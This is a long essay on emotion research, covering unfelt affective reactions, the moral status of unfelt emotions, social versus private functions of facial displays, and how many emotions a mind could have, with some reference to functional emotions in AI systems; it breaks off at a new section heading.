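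Adolphs and Andler (2018), in *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings*, give several reasons for studying emotions without relying on feelings. Infants and animals cannot report what they feel, and researchers have not agreed on another way to measure it. It is also hard to distinguish emotions from other states by feeling alone, because pain and hunger are unpleasant and motivate behaviour too. A theorist who distinguishes fear from hunger by its causes or effects is no longer relying on feeling. Adolphs and Andler add that scientists have learned much about vision and memory without first explaining what it is like to see or remember. They concede that feeling seems more central to emotion than to vision, and they expect that a complete science will eventually have to explain it.

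The neuroscientist Nicole Rust uses the same comparison in The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?* (2026). A person who remembers something has an experience, but people also talk about a laptop's memory without supposing that the laptop experiences anything. In that sense, memory is the ability to store information and use it later. Rust thinks we can understand the "functional emotions" that the company Anthropic reports in its AI model Claude in the same way, as states that serve some of the functions of emotions and may or may not be felt. She suspects another word would cause less confusion but finds it hard to think of a good one.

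Her comparison shows that a word for something mental can have a second meaning that leaves out experience. But the second meaning works well for memory because everyone agrees on what a laptop's memory has to do. There is no such agreement about emotion, and some of the features in the table are easy to satisfy. An air-conditioning system can work harder as a room gets hotter, switch between heating and cooling, and keep running after someone shuts the window. It does not generalize, however, because a hot afternoon affects only how it controls temperature. Anderson and Adolphs's definition therefore relies largely on generalization to exclude such systems. Generalization is also the feature closest to the coordination that program theorists emphasize.

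Adolphs and Andler hold that a state's function depends on its history, whether evolution, learning or engineering. They accept that a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person would therefore have no emotions until it had interacted with the world for a while. Yet if the first thing the copy saw were a tiger, it would presumably feel as frightened as anyone else. A definition on which the copy has no fear may be useful for research, but it leaves out the feeling, which would matter most to the copy.

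### Faces too brief to see

Researchers can test whether people have emotional reactions without feeling them by provoking a mild reaction and immediately asking people how they feel. Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) tried this with 39 students in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*. The students rated their thirst and then judged whether neutral faces were male or female. Just before each neutral face, another face flashed for 16 milliseconds. In a later test, the students picked out the flashed faces 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing.

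The students saw eight flashes of faces that were all happy, all neutral or all angry. They then rated their mood and arousal, and poured and drank as much of a lemon-lime drink as they liked. Some did the ratings first and others the drinking. The table gives the researchers' estimates for a student one standard deviation thirstier than average.

| Flashed faces | Poured | Drank | Mood, from −5 to 5 |
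|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 37 ml | 12 ml | 2.34 |
| Neutral | 58 ml | 29 ml | 2.02 |
| Happy | 79 ml | 46 ml | 1.70 |

The faces changed how much thirsty students drank but had no reliable effect on their mood, which if anything shifted in the opposite direction to the one expected. The faces had no reliable effect on students who were not thirsty. In a second experiment, 29 students took a single sip. Thirsty students who rated the drink straight after the flashes were willing to pay about 38 cents for a can after happy faces and 10 cents after angry ones. The faces again had no reliable effect on thirsty students' feelings, as measured by a questionnaire about 20 feelings such as "excited" and "irritable".

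Winkielman and his colleagues concluded that the faces had changed how attractive the drink was without changing anything the students could feel. Sceptics could suggest that a smiling face merely brings the idea of "good" to mind, which then affects how a person judges the drink. Winkielman and his colleagues reply that such an idea should also have affected ratings of mood and of how delicious the drink was, but it didn't. Nor would it explain why the effect depended on thirst but not on hunger.

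In *Affective realism*, a page that accompanies her book *How Emotions Are Made*, Barrett writes that people in such experiments do feel something and are only unaware of where it came from and what it does. The same thing happens in ordinary life when someone who has skipped lunch finds a colleague irritating. But the researchers asked the students how they felt, not why, so a noticeable change in feeling should have shown up in the answers. Barrett's interpretation can be right only if the change was too small or too brief for the scales to detect.

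With so few students, that is possible. Winkielman and colleagues acknowledge that a negative result is never conclusive, but they argue that a reaction strong enough to alter drinking this much should have been strong enough to notice. They are assuming that strong effects on behaviour come with strong feelings, which is part of what is in dispute. In the second experiment, students who filled in the mood questionnaire straight after the flashes then offered almost the same price after happy and angry faces, 33 and 34 cents. Those whose prices did change described their feelings later, when a brief feeling could have faded.

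Even if the researchers' interpretation is right, the students had something less than an emotion. The reaction was only positive or negative, its effect on price disappeared after a short questionnaire, and it did not extend to the taste of the drink. It therefore showed little of the persistence and generalization that Anderson and Adolphs look for in an emotion. The experiments are modest evidence that a person can have an impulse towards or away from something without feeling it, but they leave open whether a person could have a full episode of fear without feeling it.

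### Whether an unfelt emotion matters morally

Rust suggests that AI systems let researchers study emotion without the ethical concerns of inducing it in conscious beings. She is right if moral standing (mattering for one's own sake) depends on consciousness. Many philosophers think it depends more specifically on being able to feel good or bad. Jeremy Bentham said we should ask whether animals can suffer, and Peter Singer argues that a stone has no interests because it can't suffer.

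Surgery provides the best argument for this view. A patient's heart rate and blood pressure may rise at the first cut even under a general anaesthetic, yet nobody considers the operation cruel. A patient who is paralysed but awake lies just as still, but the operation is horrific because the patient feels it. On this view, an unfelt emotion program matters no more in itself, morally, than a raised pulse under anaesthetic. It could still matter as a sign that feeling might be present, or because of what it leads a creature to do to others.

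Other philosophers tie moral standing to preferences or interests. Their best argument is that people can be wronged without feeling it. Suppose a nurse lets strangers photograph an unconscious patient, who never finds out or suffers for it. The nurse has still wronged the patient, who would not have wanted this. If what people want counts even when they never experience the outcome, then a system that wanted things might have a moral claim on us even if it felt nothing. Emotion programs would be relevant because they set and prioritize goals, much as wanting does, so even Scarantino's sea slugs might have some small claim.

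The weakness of this argument is that the patient can feel, and perhaps preferences count only when they belong to a being that can. David Chalmers has imagined "Vulcans" who are conscious but never feel pleasure or pain, and he thinks it would plainly be wrong to kill one for convenience. That is a good reason to doubt that only good and bad feelings matter, but his Vulcans are still conscious. It is much harder to find a convincing example of wronging something that has no experience at all.

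Defenders of the preference view also have to say what counts as a preference, and whether a chess program has one because it pursues checkmate, or a lettuce because it does better with water. If a preference requires comparing possible futures and caring which one comes about, many simple emotion programs won't qualify, while a machine with elaborate plans and no emotions might.

The two views can also disagree about what is bad for a frightened creature. A robot's fear program might start twenty times in a night, and the robot might reach safety every time. If it feels the fear, it has a terrible night. If it feels nothing but has preferences that count, it gets what it wanted every time, and the fear is bad for it only if it also wanted the fear to stop.

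## Emotions that are shown to others and emotions that are not

A robot's fear program could start twenty times in a night without the robot showing any sign of it. When people scream, cry, blush or grin, other people respond. If some emotions exist mainly to get those responses, a mind that lived alone would have no use for them. Regret seems to serve its purpose without anyone else seeing it. These may be two kinds of emotion, but that depends on what displays are for, which researchers have argued about since Darwin.

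### Signals, cues and honesty

A man who has twisted his ankle limps home and groans as he sits down next to his wife. She can tell from either the limp or the groan that he is in pain. The limp keeps weight off the ankle, and he would limp even if he were alone. The groan does not help the ankle, and he may groan because she is there to hear it. If so, the groan is a signal, a display that exists because of its effect on others. The limp is a cue, which others can read although it does not exist for that purpose.

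In *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, Smit (2016) bases the evolutionary version of this distinction on the history of both the behaviour and the response.

| | Did the behaviour evolve to affect others? | Did their response evolve to fit the behaviour? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Yes | Yes | A dog baring its teeth in a contest |
| Cue | No | Yes | The height of a predator |
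| Coercion | Yes | No | A push |

Signals often begin as cues. A dog has to draw back its lips before it bites, so an animal that noticed the bared teeth could flee or threaten back before being bitten. Once other animals reacted this way, a dog could win a contest by baring its teeth without biting, and selection on both sides turned the movement into a threat. Smit thinks blushing has a similar history, beginning as a widening of blood vessels near the skin and becoming a signal of embarrassment.

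Others will keep responding to a signal only if it is usually reliable. Suppose every animal retreats from bared teeth. An animal that bared its teeth at everyone, whether or not it was ready to fight, would win every contest and leave more offspring. Empty threats would spread until animals that ignored them did better than those that retreated. Smit concludes that signalling lasts only where it benefits both sender and receiver.

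Signals are easy to keep honest when the signaller and the receiver have the same interests. A vervet monkey that gives an alarm call when it sees an eagle helps save its relatives and has nothing to gain by misleading them. When interests conflict, the most popular explanation of honesty has been Amotz Zahavi's idea that signals are reliable because they are costly to produce. *The Handicap Principle*, a history of that idea, calls it erroneous, and *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that honest signals can cost nothing.

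Suppose a meal is worth 10 to a hungry chick and 2 to a full one, and either chick loses 3 by begging for it. Overall, the hungry chick gains 7 by begging and the full one loses 1, so a parent can trust a chick that begs. Now suppose a hungry chick loses nothing by begging but a full one still loses 3. The parent can trust begging just as much. Begging is honest in both cases because a full chick would end up worse off by lying. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* describes experiments on people that tested whether signals are kept honest by what honest signallers lose or by what liars would lose, and the results supported the second explanation.

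People also remember who has misled them. In *The Behavioral Ecology View of Facial Displays, 25 Years Later*, the psychologist Fridlund (2015) describes a used-car salesman who smiles warmly and cheats nearly everyone. A customer needs to know whether the salesman's smile predicts a fair deal, not whether he feels happy. In Fridlund's view, people keep a running average of how reliable each acquaintance's displays have been and adjust their trust accordingly.

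### Ekman's face and Fridlund's

According to Ekman, when something disgusts a person, a program in the nervous system wrinkles the nose, and people anywhere in the world would make the same expression if nothing interfered. Social conventions, which Ekman calls display rules, often do interfere. People learn to look solemn at funerals and pleased with disappointing presents. But signs of the real emotion may still show, perhaps as a clenched fist during a polite smile.

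Ekman's best-known evidence came from American and Japanese participants who watched a disgusting film. The two groups made similar faces in private but different faces in company, and Ekman inferred that display rules caused the difference. The psychologist James Russell objects, in *Debate* (Cordaro, Fridlund and colleagues, 2015), that nobody had specified a rule beforehand or shown that the Japanese followed one and the Americans did not, so the only evidence for the rule was the difference it was supposed to explain.

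Fridlund sees a facial display as a move in a social exchange, much like a word or a gesture. Young (2018), in *A radical new theory proposes that facial expressions are not emotional displays*, compares this interpretation with the view that facial expressions display emotions.

| Display | Emotion, on the traditional view | What it gets others to do, on Fridlund's view |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | Happiness | Play or be friendly |
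| Pout | Sadness | Give help or protection |
| Scowl | Anger | Submit |
| Gasp | Fear | Hold off an attack, because the gasper is giving in or about to retreat |
| Wrinkled nose | Disgust | Change the direction of the encounter |

Fridlund gives the example of a woman who accuses her partner of cheating, with a furious voice and face. The performance ends the relationship or resets its terms. She may be devastated, or relieved because she cheated first and needs a distraction. Fridlund thinks we can explain her facial expression by its effect on her partner, without settling which emotion she has.

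One objection is that people who show what they intend to do give away an advantage. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs raised this problem about animal signals, and the philosopher Scarantino put it to Fridlund in the debate. Fridlund answered that a threatening face means an attack may follow unless the other person backs down. A threat that works takes less effort than a fight and is safer.

Fridlund also says that natural selection acts on displays themselves and not on whatever produces them. That is true, but something in a person still has to determine when to scowl and when to smile, based on the situation, the person's goals and who is watching. An emotion program like those Cosmides and Tooby describe would already have most of this information. They list communication as one of ten things that fear may change, and their theory doesn't require it to change in the same way each time.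 Fridlund's account is therefore a much stronger objection to Ekman's version of the program view than to theirs.

### Bowlers, medallists and a friend in the next room

A bowling alley is a good place to compare the two accounts because bowlers have their backs to their friends when they succeed and turn round a few seconds later. Robert Kraut and Robert Johnston observed 1,793 balls for *Social and emotional messages of smiling* (1979). Bowlers often smiled while looking at or talking to other people, but not necessarily after a strike or a spare. For another 166 balls, they compared bowlers' faces when turned towards the pins and when turned towards friends. According to All About Psychology's *The Psychology of Smiling*, 4% of bowlers smiled after a strike or spare while still facing the pins, and 42% smiled once they had turned round.

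Kraut and Johnston also recorded 3,726 faces at an ice hockey game and 663 pedestrians. The pedestrians smiled much more when they were talking, but only slightly more in good weather than in bad. The hockey fans smiled when they were interacting with other people, but also when the game went well for their team. In *Why Bowlers Smile*, Kraut compares the human smile to the bared-teeth display that other primates use to appease one another and make friends.

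The bowlers are weaker evidence against Ekman than they seem, because a person watching the last pin wobble may be too intent on it to be happy yet. This is less of a problem with Olympic gold medallists, who have had time to take in their victory before they receive the medal. José-Miguel Fernández-Dols and a colleague published a study of such winners in 1995, and his group later studied judo winners, bowlers and football fans. According to Russell's summary of the results, intensely happy people rarely smiled except during a social exchange, in settings where they were unlikely to be hiding anything. But a medal ceremony is solemn as well as happy, and a winner close to tears is probably feeling more than one emotion.

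Fridlund (1991), in *Sociality of Solitary Smiling*, had more control over company and mood. Sixty-four students watched a film lasting just over 13 minutes, with babies, a dog, sea otters and a comedy sketch. Sixteen came to the laboratory alone, and the other 48 each brought a friend. Fridlund told some of the 48 that their friend was taking psychological tests down the hall, and others that their friend was watching the same film in another room. The rest watched with their friend. Electrodes on the students' cheeks measured the muscles that produce a smile, though Fridlund told the students that the electrodes picked up brain waves. Afterwards, the students rated how happy they had felt during the film.

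| Where the student thought the friend was | Left cheek (microvolts) | Right cheek (microvolts) | Happiness, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No friend came | 15 | 20 | 58.1 |
| Taking tests elsewhere | 18 | 20 | 60.8 |
| Watching the film elsewhere | 27 | 26 | 53.6 |
| In the next seat | 27 | 27 | 65.4 |

The muscle figures are approximate conversions from Fridlund's logarithms. Students who thought a friend was watching the film elsewhere smiled about as much as those who had a friend next to them, and clearly more than those who had come alone. They also gave the lowest happiness ratings, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Fridlund then described the experiment to 24 undergraduates and to five graduate students who studied faces and emotion. Both groups expected smiling to rise and fall with happiness.

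With sixteen students in each condition and one rating for a long film, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate link between happiness and smiling. The overall effect of company only just reached statistical significance. But other researchers have found similar effects of imagined company, and Fridlund cites a consistent result from a 1979 study. People watching alone rated films of a monkey, a dog and the ocean as equally pleasant, but they smiled at the animals and hardly at all at the ocean. The published report left out the ocean film.

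Happiness may still affect how people smile. Fridlund cites Ursula Hess and two colleagues among those who replicated the influence of company. The title of their 1995 paper names both the underlying emotional state and the social situation as causes of how intensely people smile.

Ekman and Dacher Keltner dismissed such studies at first because they did not separate smiles that tighten the muscles around the eyes, which Ekman considered genuine, from other smiles. Fridlund replies that the "genuine" kind depends on company at least as much as other smiles do, and that people can produce it on purpose. By 1997 Ekman had accepted that some people may follow display rules even when alone. This weakened his own evidence, since the faces that the American and Japanese participants made in private might have followed display rules too.

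Fridlund's theory has a similar weakness. In *Facial Displays Are Tools for Social Influence*, Crivelli and Fridlund extend the possible audience to imaginary people, animals and even objects. If a person making a face alone can always have an imagined audience, no face made alone can count against the theory. The experiment with the absent friends is still convincing because Fridlund changed what the students believed and predicted how their faces would change.

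### How often the expected face appears

If emotions automatically produced facial expressions, the two should usually occur together. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, combined studies of happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. Where researchers had coded complete expressions muscle by muscle, the average rate of co-occurrence was 0.13, where 1 would mean that the expression always accompanied the emotion. The rate rose to 0.23 when partial expressions were included. The average correlation between the strength of the emotion and the strength of the expression was 0.30. The link between emotion and expected expression was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

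Durán and Fernández-Dols conclude that these emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted facial expressions. A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. It points out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and argues that it would have been larger if the analysis had included studies of amusement and studies that followed the same person over time.

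They are using different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable in social psychology, where most behaviour has many causes. But it means that the strength of the emotion accounts for about 9% of the variation in facial expression, which is very little for a program that is supposed to produce the expression automatically. Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, who defend a revised form of Ekman's theory, put typical correlations between 0.25 and 0.40 and accept that the link is weak.

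They add that laboratories rarely produce the sort of fear or anger that people feel outside them. Participants might therefore not show the expected facial expressions because their emotions are weak, or because they hide them out of politeness. Reisenzein and two colleagues (2013) reviewed laboratory experiments in *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* and concluded that neither explanation seems able to account for the missing expressions. Surprise and disgust came with the facial expressions traditionally linked to them in only a minority of cases. Amusement was the exception, since several studies found that it was closely linked to smiling.

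### What a smile or a laugh gets others to do

A woman finishing a crossword alone may be happy without showing it. In Oatley and Johnson-Laird's theory, happiness keeps her going because her plan is working, and that doesn't require a smile. If she is doing the crossword with her brother, a smile can keep him going too. Similarly, the bowler who turns round has already scored, but smiling invites friends to enjoy the score and makes the evening more likely to continue.

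People also smile at one another when they are unhappy. Hess (2025), in *Emotional Behavior*, gives the example of someone who feels lousy but forces a smile for a person who has been kind to them. The smile misrepresents their mood but conveys real appreciation. Ekman's account treats it as a false smile, while on Fridlund's it would be false only if the person did not mean to be friendly. Fridlund's account fits better with how people treat one another, since few of us feel deceived when we learn that a polite host had a headache.

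Smiling takes almost no effort, so something other than effort must keep people fairly honest when they smile. Between friends, the most likely reasons are that both want the friendship and that they will meet again. Neither reason applies to a salesman and a customer who will never come back.

Laughter probably comes from play. Crivelli and Fridlund discuss an idea, dating back to Darwin and Ewald Hecker, that parents everywhere tickle their babies, who laugh by reflex. The tickling grows into games, and the games into jokes, until the child laughs without being touched. A baby's laugh encourages the parent to tickle again, and an adult's laugh can similarly encourage a friend to tell another story. If this is right, the social use of laughter could develop afresh in each generation.

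However, people also laugh when things are not going well. According to *Chapter 6* of a textbook on emotion, George Bonanno and Keltner found in 2004 that people laughed, and smiled the supposedly genuine smile, while speaking about injustice but not while speaking about happiness or pride. Happiness seems unlikely to cause this pattern. People who complain may laugh to keep a listener on their side, but the finding does not show this.

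### Sadness in company and alone

The same study linked sadness much more closely to its expected facial expression. People looked sad when they spoke about loss, and those who looked sad reported more distress at the end. Fridlund interprets the sad face as a request for help or protection. When the writer whose publisher cancelled her book starts to cry, a friend may sit with her, cook dinner or suggest another editor.

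A sad face alone is not a very clear request. In a study Hess describes, people who judged still pictures of spontaneous expressions recognized happiness 73% of the time, but sadness only 32%. Tears are easier to notice and harder to produce at will. Küster points out in *Hidden Tears and Scrambled Joy* that they also blur vision, and the example of the chicks suggests how this could make them more trustworthy. Blurred vision is a serious handicap to someone who still intends to fight, but a minor one to someone who has already lost. This is speculative, and it does not explain why people cry at reconciliations and in triumph, as Fridlund notes they do.

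The request for help seems pointless if the writer gets the news alone at night and the publisher has gone bankrupt, so nobody can rescue the book. She will still be sad, and may well cry. Someone who thinks sadness is an appeal could say that she has company in her imagination. Fridlund treats grief this way, because the bereaved long for reunion with a particular person, and he and two colleagues have reported effects of imagined company for unpleasant scenes as well as pleasant ones. Friends can also help with the consequences of a loss they can't reverse, by lending her money or showing her that they still think she can write.

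A simpler explanation for crying when no help can come is that the trigger responds to every serious loss, whether or not anyone is nearby. Such a trigger would give many false alarms but still be useful, because crying unheard wastes little, whereas failing to cry when someone would have helped could be disastrous. It makes sense to walk round a tree that almost certainly hides no predator for the same reason.

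These answers explain her tears better than they explain the other effects of her sadness. She loses interest in food and doesn't answer the phone, though someone who needs help would be expected to answer it. Her behaviour makes more sense if sadness is a withdrawal from a failed goal, as Oatley and Johnson-Laird proposed. But withdrawal does not require tears or a change in facial expression.

The two accounts may describe different stages. A small child who loses his mother in a crowd cries loudly at first, while she may still come back, and may go quiet if nobody appears. Adults can go through both stages in an evening, or alternate between them. If the accounts do describe different stages, tears should depend on whether likely helpers are around, and people should hide them from rivals. The loss of interest should be about the same whoever is there, and should end when the person finds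 a new goal or recovers the old one. An experiment could test this by giving people the same disappointment alone, with a friend or with a competitor, and recording their facial expressions and how long they persist at the next task.

Present evidence suggests that sadness is better understood as withdrawal than as crying, because withdrawal also accounts for sadness that nobody sees. Crying seems more like something sadness can trigger when help might be available. If so, someone who isn't crying may still be sad, and their sadness may have a function even when help would be useless.

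### How a frightened face helps its owner

A display can help the person who makes it as well as those who see it. In 2008, Joshua Susskind and colleagues asked people to pose fearful and disgusted faces. The fearful face, with raised brows and wide eyes, gave them a wider view, which helps to locate a threat, and let them draw in more air through the nose. The disgusted face had the opposite effects, and narrowing the nose keeps out foul air.

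The faces may have begun this way and become signals later, as a dog's bared teeth did. The Association for Psychological Science's *What Are Emotion Expressions For?* summarizes a similar proposal by Azim Shariff and Jessica Tracy. According to Nikolic (2026), emotional expressions in general first helped to regulate the body and motivate behaviour, and only later informed others.

Susskind's participants were posing the fearful face, so the finding shows what the face can do for someone, not how often frightened people make it. Russell mentions an experiment in which people felt afraid during a horror film but rarely made the face. They had no reason to look for a way out, and he suspects that the face comes from looking around for an escape route. If he is right, someone searching for lost keys might make a slight version of the face without being afraid, while someone frightened of a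 medical result might not make it.

Crivelli and Fridlund report that people in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea interpret a wide-eyed gasp as a threat rather than as fear. In experiments, they match the expression to threats, and for more than a century their carvings have shown flying witches who gasp to frighten villagers. This is evidence against the idea that everyone interprets the expression in the same way, but it doesn't show what expression Trobrianders make when they are in danger.

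Showing fear is sometimes dangerous. Küster notes that it may attract a predator's attention or reveal that a person is ready to give up what they have without a fight. A man facing a mugger might see better with his eyes wide open but be safer if he looked calm, so no single fixed expression could suit every kind of fear.

### States that others rarely need to see

A signal can evolve only if senders gain on average when others know about their state. This is doubtful for several emotions, including jealousy. A man who suspects that his partner is seeing a colleague starts to notice late meetings and remember odd phone calls. This works better if neither his partner nor the colleague knows that he is watching. If he shows his jealousy, they may become more careful, and the colleague learns that the man feels insecure. Once he is sure, showing jealousy openly might frighten off the colleague,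 but by then the useful signal may be anger.

Regret has little need to be shown to others. A woman who sold her flat a month before prices rose will go over the decision and wait longer next time, whether or not anyone finds out. She may tell a friend that she regrets it, but regret has no distinctive facial expression. If the decision had hurt someone, letting them know she regretted it would matter more, and her regret would be closer to guilt.

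Boredom and curiosity mostly direct the attention of the person who has them. Boredom makes a student look for something better to do than listen to a lecture, and curiosity keeps a child examining a beetle. A yawn or a fixed stare can reveal these emotions to others, so the student hides his yawn from the lecturer. Such behaviour is usually a cue, but it becomes a signal when someone uses it for its effect, as when a host yawns openly to get a guest to leave.

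Fatigue is similar. Its main function is to make further effort unattractive. Heavy eyelids and slow steps are side effects that others can read. Whether it helps to show these signs depends on who sees them. A tired child benefits if her mother notices, but a runner in the last lap hopes that the other runners don't.

Pain seems more likely to serve both uses, guiding the person who feels it and informing others. It makes people pull a hand from the stove and keep weight off a bad ankle, which helps whether or not anyone else is around. Cries and grimaces also bring help, and Fridlund cites experiments in which the presence of others affected the faces people made when they were in pain or saw someone else in pain. Hurt animals and people may have good reason to stay silent near a predator or an enemy. Whether it is useful for others to know about the pain can change even when its cause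 stays the same.

People can signal emotions through touch, sound and body movement as well as the face, so researchers who looked only at faces would wrongly classify gratitude, awe, pride and embarrassment as emotions that are not shown to others. Keltner and Cordaro say that gratitude has no distinctive face or sound, but that people can convey it with a brief touch that resembles grooming in other primates. Awe has a recognizable sound, but they doubt that people can reliably identify it from the face alone. They also think that pride and embarrassment need movements of the head or body as well as a smile.

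### Two kinds of emotion or two uses

Fear can be shown to others or work without an audience, so calling emotions "broadcast" or "non-social" would not divide them into two kinds. ("Broadcast" here means shown to other people, unlike the internal broadcast, which reaches only parts of one mind.) Suppose a girl hears a burglar, hides in a wardrobe and keeps completely quiet. When her father comes home, she screams. Her hearing, memory and wish to be safe are those of a frightened person both times, and we would say she had the same emotion both times.

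The studies of smiling support the same conclusion for happiness. The students in Fridlund's study reported roughly the same happiness whether or not they thought a friend was watching, but they smiled more when they thought one was. Sad people can stay withdrawn in private, while their crying depends on who is with them. In all three cases, a single emotion changes things inside a person and can also change what others do, and the size of each effect depends on the circumstances.

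Parkinson, in *Author Reply*, disagrees with this division. He argues that an emotion is a relation between people, and that facial movements are part of it rather than the result of something that has already happened inside one person. His account fits a quarrel well, since each scowl makes the other person angrier and neither could have become so angry alone. But it is a poor account of the girl in the wardrobe, because it implies that her fear would be incomplete until someone could see it.

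Emotions differ a great deal in how far they serve the person who has them and how far they serve as signals to others. Regret mostly does the first and embarrassment mostly the second. Keltner and Cordaro describe the display of embarrassment as appeasing others by showing a commitment to social norms, which requires others to be present. Even so, a man alone in the shower may wince when he remembers a stupid remark he made, and be more careful at the next party. This private use of embarrassment still depends on his having a social life. An animal that never met its own kind could be afraid, and might give up on goals it could not reach, but it would never be in a situation that called for embarrassment.

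## What could make an emotion more complex than a human one

Just as an animal that lives alone may have no use for embarrassment, humans may have no use for emotions suited to situations they never face. For example, a software agent might split into two copies that do separate jobs and merge again in the evening. It would then remember two different afternoons. One copy might have made a promise that the other's plans rule out, or come to trust a man whom the other caught lying. If the agent merged every evening, it could well benefit from an emotion program that changed its attention, memory and goals together until it had dealt with such conflicts. Humans never have to reconcile two sets of their own memories from the same afternoon, so they have nothing quite like this emotion.

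Whether the agent's emotion would be more complex than jealousy, say, depends on what "more complex" means.

| Sense | A human case | More of it |
|---|---|---|
| More distinct emotions | Fear and guilt are separate states | Hundreds of states as different as fear and guilt |
| Finer triggers | A parent worries about one kind of cough and ignores another | Separate reactions to situations that people treat as the same |
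| More processes coordinated | Fear changes hearing, memory and heart rate | A state that also controls a process humans lack, such as merging memories |
| Longer or nested episodes | Shame at having envied a friend | Several more layers of emotion about emotion |
| States shared between minds | A quarrel in which each scowl provokes the next | One state that runs across several minds at once |
| Richer feeling | Nostalgia that is both pleasant and painful | An experience with many more parts that its owner can tell apart |

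A mind could exceed humans in one of these ways and fall short in the others. The merging agent's emotion would control a process that humans lack, but the agent might feel nothing. Another mind could have a thousand emotions that are all cruder than human ones.

Lasting longer probably adds the least to an emotion's complexity. In *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman (2004) describes grief and jealousy as long-term dispositions that surface when there is a reminder or when other demands on attention subside. A grudge held for three hundred years would be no more complex than one held for a week, unless its holder kept finding new things to resent.

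States shared between minds are harder to assess, because people already influence each other's emotions. Parks, Atluru and colleagues (2025), in *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI*, suggest that a person and a chatbot can divide the work of an emotional episode between them, even if the chatbot feels nothing. A fully shared state would need a closer connection, in which alarm in one mind changed the other's memory and goals without the second mind first noticing and interpreting a frightened face.

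### How many emotions people have

To say that a mind has more emotions than a human, we need a count of human emotions. The best-known recent count comes from Cowen and Keltner (2017), in *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients*. They showed people 2,185 short videos. Some participants picked words for their reaction from a list of 34, and others rated it on 14 scales, such as valence, arousal and safety. The videos reliably produced 27 kinds of reported experience, and labels such as "amusement" described the reports better than valence and arousal did. Some of these kinds blended into each other, as anxiety did into fear, fear into horror and horror into disgust.

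The number 27 depends on the method of analysis. Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, looked for clusters in the same ratings without assuming any categories. One method could not reliably reduce the 34 words to a smaller number, and another suggested five groups. When they used the 14 scales instead of the words, they found three clusters, one of which combined awe, nostalgia and sexual desire with three other categories. No analysis of these word ratings could have found a thirty-fifth emotion, because the list had only 34 words. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used the same videos and the same 34 categories in North America, Europe and Japan, so its ratings have the same limit.

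Azari and colleagues also discuss a study in which people wore heart monitors for 14 days and described their emotions in their own words. Three participants whose results they show in detail used 26, 17 and 9 different labels. Their heart measurements fell into 4, 5 and 7 clusters respectively, so the person with the fewest labels had the most bodily patterns. Three people are far too few to establish a trend, but they illustrate that someone who uses more words for emotions doesn't necessarily have more distinct bodily states.

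Jackson, Watts and colleagues, in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, compared emotion words in 2,474 languages by looking for single words that cover two concepts. In Persian, for example, *ænduh* means both grief and regret, while in a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, *dard* means both grief and anxiety. The researchers mapped such links among 24 emotion concepts in 20 language families and measured how similarly each pair of families grouped the concepts. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, emotion concepts averaged 0.09 and colour concepts 0.35. Geographically closer families grouped emotions more similarly, as one would expect if people learn these groupings from ancestors and neighbours.

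There was also some common structure. Valence best explained which emotions shared a word, followed by arousal. The other four dimensions the researchers tested explained much less.

These results are better evidence about vocabulary than about the number of emotions. English speakers use "hot" for both chilli and boiling water but can easily tell the two sensations apart. Persian speakers may tell grief from regret just as easily. Jackson and colleagues suggest only that emotional experience may also vary between cultures.

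### A toy calculation

The numbers in this calculation are invented, but they help to show how the number of possible emotions might grow with the number of parts in a mind. Cosmides and Tooby list ten kinds of change in fear. Suppose a mind has ten processes, and each can be turned down, left as normal or turned up. The number of possible configurations is

3¹⁰ = 59,049.

A mind with ten processes, each with three possible states, has 3¹⁰ configurations, or 59,049. If every configuration were an emotion, 27 emotions would be one in 2,187 of those available to that mind. Doubling the number of processes squares the number of configurations, so a mind with twenty processes has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

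But most configurations would be useless. A body cannot usefully slow the heart and prepare to sprint at the same time. If the ten processes belonged to three groups, and all the processes in a group had to change together, only 3³ = 27 configurations would be possible. The match with Cowen and Keltner's total is a coincidence, but the drop from 59,049 shows how much the number of configurations depends on whether the processes can vary independently.

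A useful configuration also needs a situation that keeps recurring. If an animal lives through 10,000 important events in its life, and each configuration suits an equal share of them, the animal will need any particular one about once in six lifetimes. With twenty processes, it will need each one about once in 350,000 lifetimes. Natural selection can work over that many lives, but no individual could learn such a program from experience. According to Cosmides and Tooby, even a common situation justifies a separate program only if existing programs handle it badly.

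Finer triggers bring more mistakes. Suppose a general fear program is worth 8 points in any danger. A specialized program is worth 10 in the danger it was made for and 4 in any other. If the trigger identifies the danger correctly with probability *p*, the specialized program is better on average only when

10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) > 8,

which means that *p* must be greater than two-thirds. A mind that cannot tell its dangers apart that reliably does better with one kind of fear.

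Switching between configurations also takes time and effort. Suppose a more exact configuration gains one extra point per minute, but changing to it loses five points through interrupted work and bodily effort. The change is worthwhile only if the situation lasts more than five minutes. This may be the constraint that differs most between humans and machines. Adrenaline takes time to clear from the blood, while a program can change its settings almost instantly. A machine would still lose any work it abandoned, but it might benefit from many emotions too short-lived to be worthwhile in a body.

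Emotions can also combine, which gives a mind more states without more programs. Parks and colleagues summarize Robert Plutchik's theory, in which eight basic emotions blend to form others, such as love from joy and trust. Eight emotions make 28 possible pairs and ten make 45, so two additional programs could produce up to 17 new blends. Some of those pairs would be incompatible, and having two emotions at once may be no more than indecision. But combining emotions is probably an easier way to get a richer emotional life than having a separate program for every state.

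### Telling someone which of 1,000 states you are in

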